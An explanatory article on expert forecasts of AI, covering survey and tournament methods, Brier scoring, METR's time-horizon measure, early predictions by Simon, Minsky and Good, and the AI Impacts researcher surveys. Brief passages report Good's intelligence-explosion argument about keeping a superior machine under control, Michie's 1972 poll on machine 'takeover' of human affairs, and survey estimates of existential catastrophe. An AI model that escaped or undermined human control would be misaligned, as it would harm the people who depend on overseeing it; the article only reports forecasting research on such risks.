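# Expert forecasts of AI's near-, medium- and long-term effects, including self-improving systems

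## How expert forecasts of AI are made, combined and scored

Expert forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions by researchers, economists and experienced forecasters about what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect work, the economy and society. Some are remarks in interviews or essays, but those that can be compared with one another and with events mostly come from elicitation, which is any structured method of getting people to state their beliefs as numbers, such as probabilities or dates. Governments consult these numbers when setting policy, investors when allocating capital, and AI companies when planning research.

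Near-term forecasts cover about the first three years after they are made, medium-term forecasts cover three to fifteen years, and long-term forecasts cover anything later. A 2016 prediction about 2026 is therefore medium-term, even though 2026 has now come. Near-term forecasts are the easiest to check. If a forecaster in 2023 gave a probability that some AI system would score above 90% by 2025 on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, anyone could check the forecast against the result two years later.

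Nobody can yet score most long-term forecasts of AI against outcomes. The best known of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as able as people across most mental work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models drafted and staff at the research organisation RAND checked, points out that AGI would be a one-time event and had not happened at the time of writing, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. A good record on short, precise questions is some evidence of skill, but that skill may not carry over to vague questions about the distant future.

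Forecasts also depend on which event the forecaster has in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; widely used products include it; and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps can be long. In American factories, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

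### Ways of asking

The simplest design is the one-off survey, in which researchers ask a large group the same questions once. This works well for learning how opinion varies across a field or between groups. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Respondents usually work alone and hear no counter-arguments, so their answers record what they already think.

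In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, participants answer anonymously, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and each participant may then revise. The cycle usually runs two or three times. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the others. The method suits questions on which data are scarce and different specialists know different things. Answers tend to converge over the rounds, partly through learning and partly through conformity, so a narrow final range does not show that the group is right.

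In a forecasting tournament, participants answer the same questions, which have deadlines and fixed rules for deciding the outcome, and the organisers score their answers. Scoring gives people a reason to be accurate rather than interesting, and over many questions it identifies unusually good forecasters. Some tournaments also have participants argue in teams and try to persuade each other, which shows why they disagree. Scores are most informative for near-term questions. Organisers can collect forecasts and arguments about 2100, but they can't score those forecasts yet.

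In a repeated panel, the same people answer questions over months or years. The main example in AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. LEAP tracks the views of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. When two separate surveys give different results, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. A panel makes the second explanation less likely, though members still drop out. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's first comparison of answers over time, in which panellists again answered a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

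In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. If a contract that pays one dollar when the event happens trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%. Manifold works this way, while Metaculus pools and scores its users' stated probabilities without trading. Both kinds of platform react to news much faster than annual surveys. Markets do worse on distant questions because traders must tie up money for years, and a rich trader with a stake in the AI industry can move a market that has few other participants. Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform needs a verifiable test for "AGI", and that any such test is narrower than the general idea and so easier to meet. Platforms will therefore probably give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions, even where both groups of forecasters hold the same beliefs.

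In a structured interview, a researcher asks each expert a fixed set of questions and follows up on the answers. Few people take part, so the results are weak evidence about a field as a whole, but the interviewer can find out how an expert understood a question and which assumptions led to their forecast. Interviews are useful early on, when nobody is sure what to ask. David Owen of the research group Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers in 2024 about which parts of their own work AI might take over. Written explanations can provide some of the same information from more people. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from LEAP's participants.

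### Experts and superforecasters

Studies of AI forecasts define "expert" differently. Karger and colleagues drew their economists from people who publish on AI and economics, speakers at major conferences on the subject, and faculty at the top 100 economics departments. Their industry group came from organisations that build the most advanced models, and their policy group from American think tanks and research institutions. Other studies count only published AI researchers. People in any of these groups may know a great deal about AI or labour markets without ever having had a forecast scored.

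A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and is usually not an AI specialist. The term comes from research on geopolitical forecasting in the early 2010s. Pooled forecasts from superforecasters have matched or beaten those of specialists on well-specified questions. It is unknown whether that holds for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how to weight the two kinds of expertise. Most recent studies therefore report forecasts from superforecasters and AI specialists separately.

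### Asking for a date

Researchers who want to know when something will happen can fix a probability and ask for a year ("By what year is there a 50% chance that machines can do this?"), or fix a year and ask for a probability ("What is the chance that machines can do this by 2045?").

Suppose a respondent thinks an AI milestone has a 10% chance of being reached by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. This person should answer "2045" when asked which year gives a 50% chance, and "50%" when asked for the chance by 2045. Both answers are points on the same rising curve, and a consistent respondent would give the same curve whichever way the question was asked. Real respondents often do not. This is one example of a framing effect, in which the wording or form of a question changes the answers even though its content stays the same.

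A headline that experts "expect" AGI in a certain year usually refers to the 50% year. The respondent above thinks the event is as likely to happen by 2045 as to happen later or never, which does not make 2045 itself especially likely, and sees a 10% chance that it happens by 2030. A planner worried about being caught unprepared may care more about the 10% year than the 50% year.

### Conditional forecasts and the three scenarios

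A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else happens first. Economic forecasts about AI need this form because they otherwise mix beliefs about how capable AI will become with beliefs about what capable AI would do to the economy. For example, two economists can both forecast 2.5% growth even though one expects weak AI and the other expects strong AI that firms are slow to adopt.

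Karger and colleagues separated the two by describing three levels of AI ability in 2030, which the Forecasting Research Institute also uses in LEAP. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant; in the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator; and in the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar-cell technology | Autonomous researchers cut years of work to months or days |
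| Work on a computer | Handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; tops up an online grocery cart | Can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days | Surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers; writes books of 2025 Pulitzer calibre and negotiates the contracts |
| Physical work | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | Does the dishes as fast as a person; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | Robots can help in any home or factory in the world |

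The scenarios describe what AI is able to do, whether or not it has been adopted. Regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into a business could delay the use of a system that already exists. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so a single impressive demonstration is not enough. Progress could be rapid in software but slow in robotics, so respondents chose the scenario that fitted best overall.

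Each respondent gave a probability for every scenario, a forecast of growth and other measures under each one, and a separate overall forecast. For example, an economist might give the slow scenario 40%, the moderate one 45% and the rapid one 15%, and expect annual growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% respectively. The overall forecast should then be (0.40 × 2) + (0.45 × 2.5) + (0.15 × 4), or about 2.5%, even though the economist sees a 15% chance of a scenario in which growth is twice as fast as in the slow one.

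A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so at most one of the three sets of scenario forecasts can be scored. The condition also may not cause everything forecast to accompany it. For example, an economist may expect high growth in the rapid scenario partly because rapid progress is more likely in a world with heavy investment, which would raise growth anyway.

### Combining answers

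Most studies summarise a group's forecasts by the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If three experts name 2030, 2045 and 2100, the median is 2045 and the mean (the sum divided by three) is about 2058. If the third expert says 2300 instead, the mean rises to 2125 but the median is still 2045. The median can also be used when some experts answer "never", which makes the mean impossible to calculate.

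The choice between median and mean matters just as much for probabilities. If three people put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2% and 30%, the median is 2% and the mean is 11%. The median is closer to what a typical member of the group believes, while the mean is more affected by the one person who is seriously worried, and also by anyone who misread the question or typed a wrong number. Neither is simply correct, and a report can leave a very different impression depending on which it quotes.

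A single figure also doesn't show how much forecasts vary. In LEAP's 2025 results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Murphy and colleagues found that across all of LEAP's questions, roughly half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

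### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16, so the first forecaster does better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, which is a convenient baseline.

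Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the chance is 40% has an expected score of 0.24 if they say 40% and 0.33 if they say 10%.

One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since unlikely things happen. Organisers therefore average scores over many questions. They also check calibration, or whether events a forecaster gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. For quantities, forecasters often give a range instead. The true value should fall between a well-calibrated forecaster's 20th and 80th percentiles about 60% of the time.

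The Brier score is a poor guide for very small probabilities. If a catastrophe does not occur, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.1% receive scores that differ by less than 0.0001, although the first probability was ten times higher. Determining which forecaster had better judgement would require a great many comparable questions, and catastrophes are too rare to provide them.

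### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts concern the time horizon, a measure from the research group METR of how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR contracts professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. The system is usually several times faster than a person.

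METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of leading AI systems had doubled about every seven months for six years. This gives forecasters a specific quantity to predict. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made when the leading system's horizon was about five hours. The forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. A month later, the forecaster judged it too low.

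METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long horizons are even harder to measure, and from May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended work.

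A horizon of eight hours also does not mean that AI can do any eight-hour job. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, but METR (2026) notes that most tasks that take people months require collaboration. Figures from inside companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's trend badly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's mix of tasks differs from METR's, so the comparison cannot show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but it is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a forecast of AI's ability to do whole jobs.

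### Standing problems

Some difficulties affect every design. People who agree to take part may differ from those who decline, and surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about their field. According to Sarma and colleagues, a question's framing can shift the estimated date of a single milestone by ten to fifteen years. Changing the milestone can shift the date much further. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 69 years later than the median date for machines outperforming people at every task. Many of the most important questions have no answer yet, or no agreed way of recognising one, so organisers must find a substitute. LEAP, for example, lets a later vote of its own panel settle which of the three scenarios came closest, according to a rule quoted in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting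 Research Institute's…* (2025).

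## Predictions and polls before 2016

The first forecasts of AI were the opinions of individual researchers, given in talks, essays and interviews, and polls followed slowly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, counts 19 surveys on when AI will reach roughly human level, the earliest from 1972. By 2018 the research project AI Impacts had identified about 1,300 public predictions on the subject, from single remarks to large surveys.

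### Simon and Minsky

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and write music that critics valued. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

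According to the *Lighthill Report* (1973), a British review of AI research, the best chess programs of 1972 played like experienced amateurs at English county clubs, and chess masters beat them easily. A computer first won a match against the reigning world champion in 1997, thirty years later than predicted. Simon's other deadline passed in 1980, and Minsky died in 2016, before any machine had matched people in general intelligence.

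Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many early predictions to their original sources and concluded that the optimism was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's 1960 sentence comes from a passage about the division of labour, in which he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article was carelessly written, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

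Some researchers were less optimistic. Most early AI papers gave no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy, a founder of AI, failed to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser thinks that a funder who had studied the subject for a week or so in the 1960s would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

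### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good was interested in what would happen after machines became good enough to design other machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) he wrote that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. The best-known version of his argument, usually dated 1965, is in Good (1966):

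1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

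The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption. A machine could be a better designer than any engineer and still be unable to design a machine better than itself. Even if it could, each round of improvement might be smaller or slower than the one before, so that progress levels off. Economists and computer scientists later modeled this question mathematically.

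Good offered dates alongside his argument, and Muehlhauser collected them. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000, and in 1970 he gave 1994, plus or minus ten years. The dates were wrong, but the argument does not depend on them, because it is about what follows once such a machine exists.

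### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding and asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and a middle category of robots and general problem-solving programs that was supposed to connect the other two. He found some respectable results in automation and brain modelling, though fewer than researchers had hoped, and very little in the middle category.

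He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of possible combinations of facts or moves it has to search grows very rapidly. Methods that worked for stacking blocks on an imaginary table therefore failed on anything larger, unless programmers supplied detailed human knowledge of the problem. Machine translation was the most notorious case, where enormous sums produced very little of use.

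Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill in 1972 that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought the record of earlier predictions was a good reason for doubt, and expected specialised work to do well over the next 25 years. This forecast was largely right. No general system appeared before 2000, and the commercial successes of the 1980s were "expert systems", narrow programs full of specialist knowledge. One saved the computer maker DEC about $40 million a year. His forecast that AI would break apart as a field was less accurate. In a reply printed with the report, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected that the middle category was basic research into how intelligence can arise at all, and that the other two could hardly flourish without it.

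The British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities. An overview published with the report describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. American military funding for AI fell at about the same time, partly because of disappointment with the field and partly because Congress had told the defence department to favour research with a military purpose. Historians disagree about how deep the slump was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because promising applications kept overall funding up.

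The change in forecasting is clearer. In 1977 McCarthy said that AI would take "five to 500 years". The main collection of individual forecasts has only three from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computer power. Muehlhauser thinks even the excitement about expert systems was mostly about profitable products. At a 1984 panel, near the height of that boom, researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues against raising expectations they could not meet.

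### The first polls

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the earliest known poll in 1973. It had gone the year before to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself. One question asked how many years it would be before computers showed intelligence at adult human level. About 27% of respondents said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom, whose own survey came forty years later, reprint the results as percentages that add up to 62, so those figures are probably numbers of people.)

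These answers were much more cautious than Simon's or Minsky's. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of them had still not been proved wrong. The 50-year answers fell due in 2022 and were also too early, so the largest group of respondents, who had predicted a longer wait, was right. Respondents weren't asked how confident they were, so their answers can't be scored the way a modern survey's could.

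Michie also asked his respondents about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who answered, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few "overwhelming". In June 1972 Michie and nine other men from AI research and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss such threats. They decided it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, argues that this was disingenuous and that threats to their funding were part of the motive.

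In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues described hypothetical AI products and used a Delphi study to ask experts when prototypes and commercial versions would appear, and whether their uses were desirable. After that, there were almost no surveys about human-level AI for three decades.

They returned as small polls at conferences, three of which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*:

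- **AI@50, Dartmouth College, 2006.** Participants voted with wireless devices on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 41% were for more than 50 years and another 41% for never.
- **AGI-09, 2009.** Twenty-one participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence answered on paper, with their names. The years they gave for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's), and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize.
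- **Winter Intelligence Conference, 2011.** Thirty-five people, 41% of those asked, answered anonymously. Their median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050.

The first two polls were only three years apart, and no advance in that time explains the difference in their results. The Dartmouth audience was broad and included the surviving pioneers of the 1950s, while most people at AGI conferences had chosen to work on general AI because they thought it feasible. The Dartmouth question also set a higher standard, since it covered every aspect of intelligence.

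### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to address this by asking four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts later used the same term for a higher standard, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to name the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI existed, assuming no major disruption to science. Respondents also assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

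| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Good or extremely good | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 41% | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 53% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 61% | 19% | 6% |
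| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 52% | 31% | 18% |

The years are medians and the outcome figures are means. People at the AGI conferences supplied 42% of replies, gave the earliest 50% year and saw the greatest danger, so the overall figures lean towards their views. The most-cited authors put the chance of catastrophe at 8%, a third of the AGI group's figure. The medians leave out anyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year, and counting them would move the 90% median later than 2075.

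Respondents also estimated how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every person in most professions soon after HLMI existed, which tested part of Good's argument. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. For the most-cited authors, it was 5% and 50%. Most respondents therefore accepted that machines would go well beyond human ability, but few expected this to happen suddenly.

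People who thought the subject misguided may have been less likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since 1965, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by email and got three more replies. These did not suggest that the missing experts expected later dates, but three replies are too few to be sure.

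### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, experts always put human-level AI about twenty years away, soon enough to attract interest but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* with a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability if there was one, and the median expert's answer when a prediction combined several opinions. Some cases required judgement, since "within thirty years" could mean either a range with its midpoint at fifteen years or thirty years exactly.

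Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and explained that people become good at judgements when they get quick feedback, which forecasters of human-level AI do not get. They found little support for a rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected end of life.

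Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model. As a result, several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

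Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Armstrong saw a tendency to favour that range in every group but the last, although nearly three quarters of the predictions by other AI researchers fell outside it. The differences between groups do not show which is more accurate.

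The joke also implies that the distance stays the same over time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* checked this on a cleaned, deduplicated set of 65 predictions, which had a median distance of 30 years. All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than that, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distances, but most of the set dates from a period of about twenty years, which is too short to show that the distance always stays the same.

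Polls fit the joke even less well. The median answer was between 20 and 50 years away in 1972, more than 50 in 2006, 39 in 2011, and 37 among the most-cited authors in 2013. One reason polls differ from public statements is that people are more likely to announce a date if it is surprising. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with surveys of similar people and finds that the surveys give dates roughly a decade later, although about half of the surveys show no clear gap. The public statements also come from a few narrow sources. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the first AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

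## The AI Impacts surveys of researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, which makes its Expert Survey on Progress in AI the longest-running series of its kind. Katja Grace has led every round. Between the first and last rounds, the date by which researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2042. In every round, however, they put the date when machines could do every job more than 50 years after their date for HLMI, and nobody has fully explained the gap.

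### Who answered, and what dates they gave

AI Impacts finds its respondents through published research. In the first two rounds it invited researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, and wrote to everyone who had published in these venues the previous year and whose address it could find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the source of the figures below for the first three rounds. AI Impacts did not publish the fourth round until September 2026, and a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives its main results.

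| Round | People invited | Replies | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 259 on HLMI, 97 on full automation | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at the same conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues (20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked) | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
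| December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues (19,874 addresses) | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues give both 2136 and 2138 as the date for full automation in the 2016 survey. An earlier version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), reports that AI Impacts first gave the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

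The HLMI date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were about fourteen months apart, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that. The wider range of venues in 2023 does not seem to explain the 13-year shift. Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI dates of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed by about three months from those of respondents who had not.

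The 10% date, by contrast, moved later and then partly back, from 2025 in the first round to 2029 in the second and 2027 in the third. Researchers in 2023 therefore thought HLMI much more likely by mid-century than those surveyed in 2016 had, but no more likely in the next few years.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the latest round probably under-represents people who work at the companies building the most advanced models, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so the 2042 date reflects opinion from the end of 2024.

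### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Half receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the number of years. The other half receive the years (10, 20 and 40 from now for HLMI) and supply the probabilities. To combine the two sets of answers, AI Impacts needs a curve for each person showing the chance that the milestone has been reached by any given year.

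Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50. (These were the median answers in 2023 from people who had to supply years.) AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to the three points. Gamma distributions are a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, and two numbers, called shape and scale, fix each curve completely. The fitting procedure chooses the two numbers that minimise

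(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

where each *p* is a probability from the respondent and each *q* is the curve's value for the same year. A curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years works well here. It gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50. It also supplies figures for years that the respondent never considered, such as about 69% within 30 years.

AI Impacts then averages the curves vertically, taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. AI Impacts treats an answer of "never" as 100 million years, so that respondent's curve stays near zero and lowers the average even for distant years.

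Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) to find out how much these choices matter. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points, and Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried flexible curves that pass through all three points and, separately, a different formula for measuring the quality of a fit. Neither changed the group's curve much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

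The choice between mean and median made a large difference. If three people give a milestone chances of 2%, 5% and 80% by some early year, the mean is 29% and the median is 5%. If they give 20%, 95% and 98% by a much later year, the mean is 71% and the median is 95%. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher than the mean curve, which makes the group look more certain about the timing. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, full automation and each of the four occupations in the survey.

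The effect is greatest for full automation of labour. Using AI Impacts' own method, Adamczewski found that the average probability reaches 80% in 2843, though few respondents had a date near that in mind. Adamczewski also plotted the probabilities that respondents' curves gave for 2080 and 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. An average date in the 2110s therefore falls between the two groups and describes neither well. Opinion on HLMI also varied widely but was never split so sharply.

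Adamczewski's preferred version uses medians and gives the HLMI and full-automation questions equal weight. It puts the chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These dates blend answers to two questions, so they don't correct the 2047 figure, and Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement on the mean. They do show how much a headline date depends on the analyst's choices. Respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended the work to readers.

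### Asking for a year or for a probability

People asked how likely an event is by a given year make later forecasts than people asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability. In 2023, the first group's average curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057, and the second group's after 17 years, in 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

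The difference also appears in the raw answers. People asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 50%. Adamczewski gives another example, about when machines could fully replace retail salespeople. People asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median of 50%, but about 85% of those asked when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

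AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the groups should have held the same beliefs on average. The effect appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, always in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. The effect cannot account for the shift between 2022 and 2023, since the mix of versions was the same in both years. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

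### Every task and every job

Full automation of labour is reached when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. HLMI applies the same standard to tasks. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation immediately or very soon afterwards.

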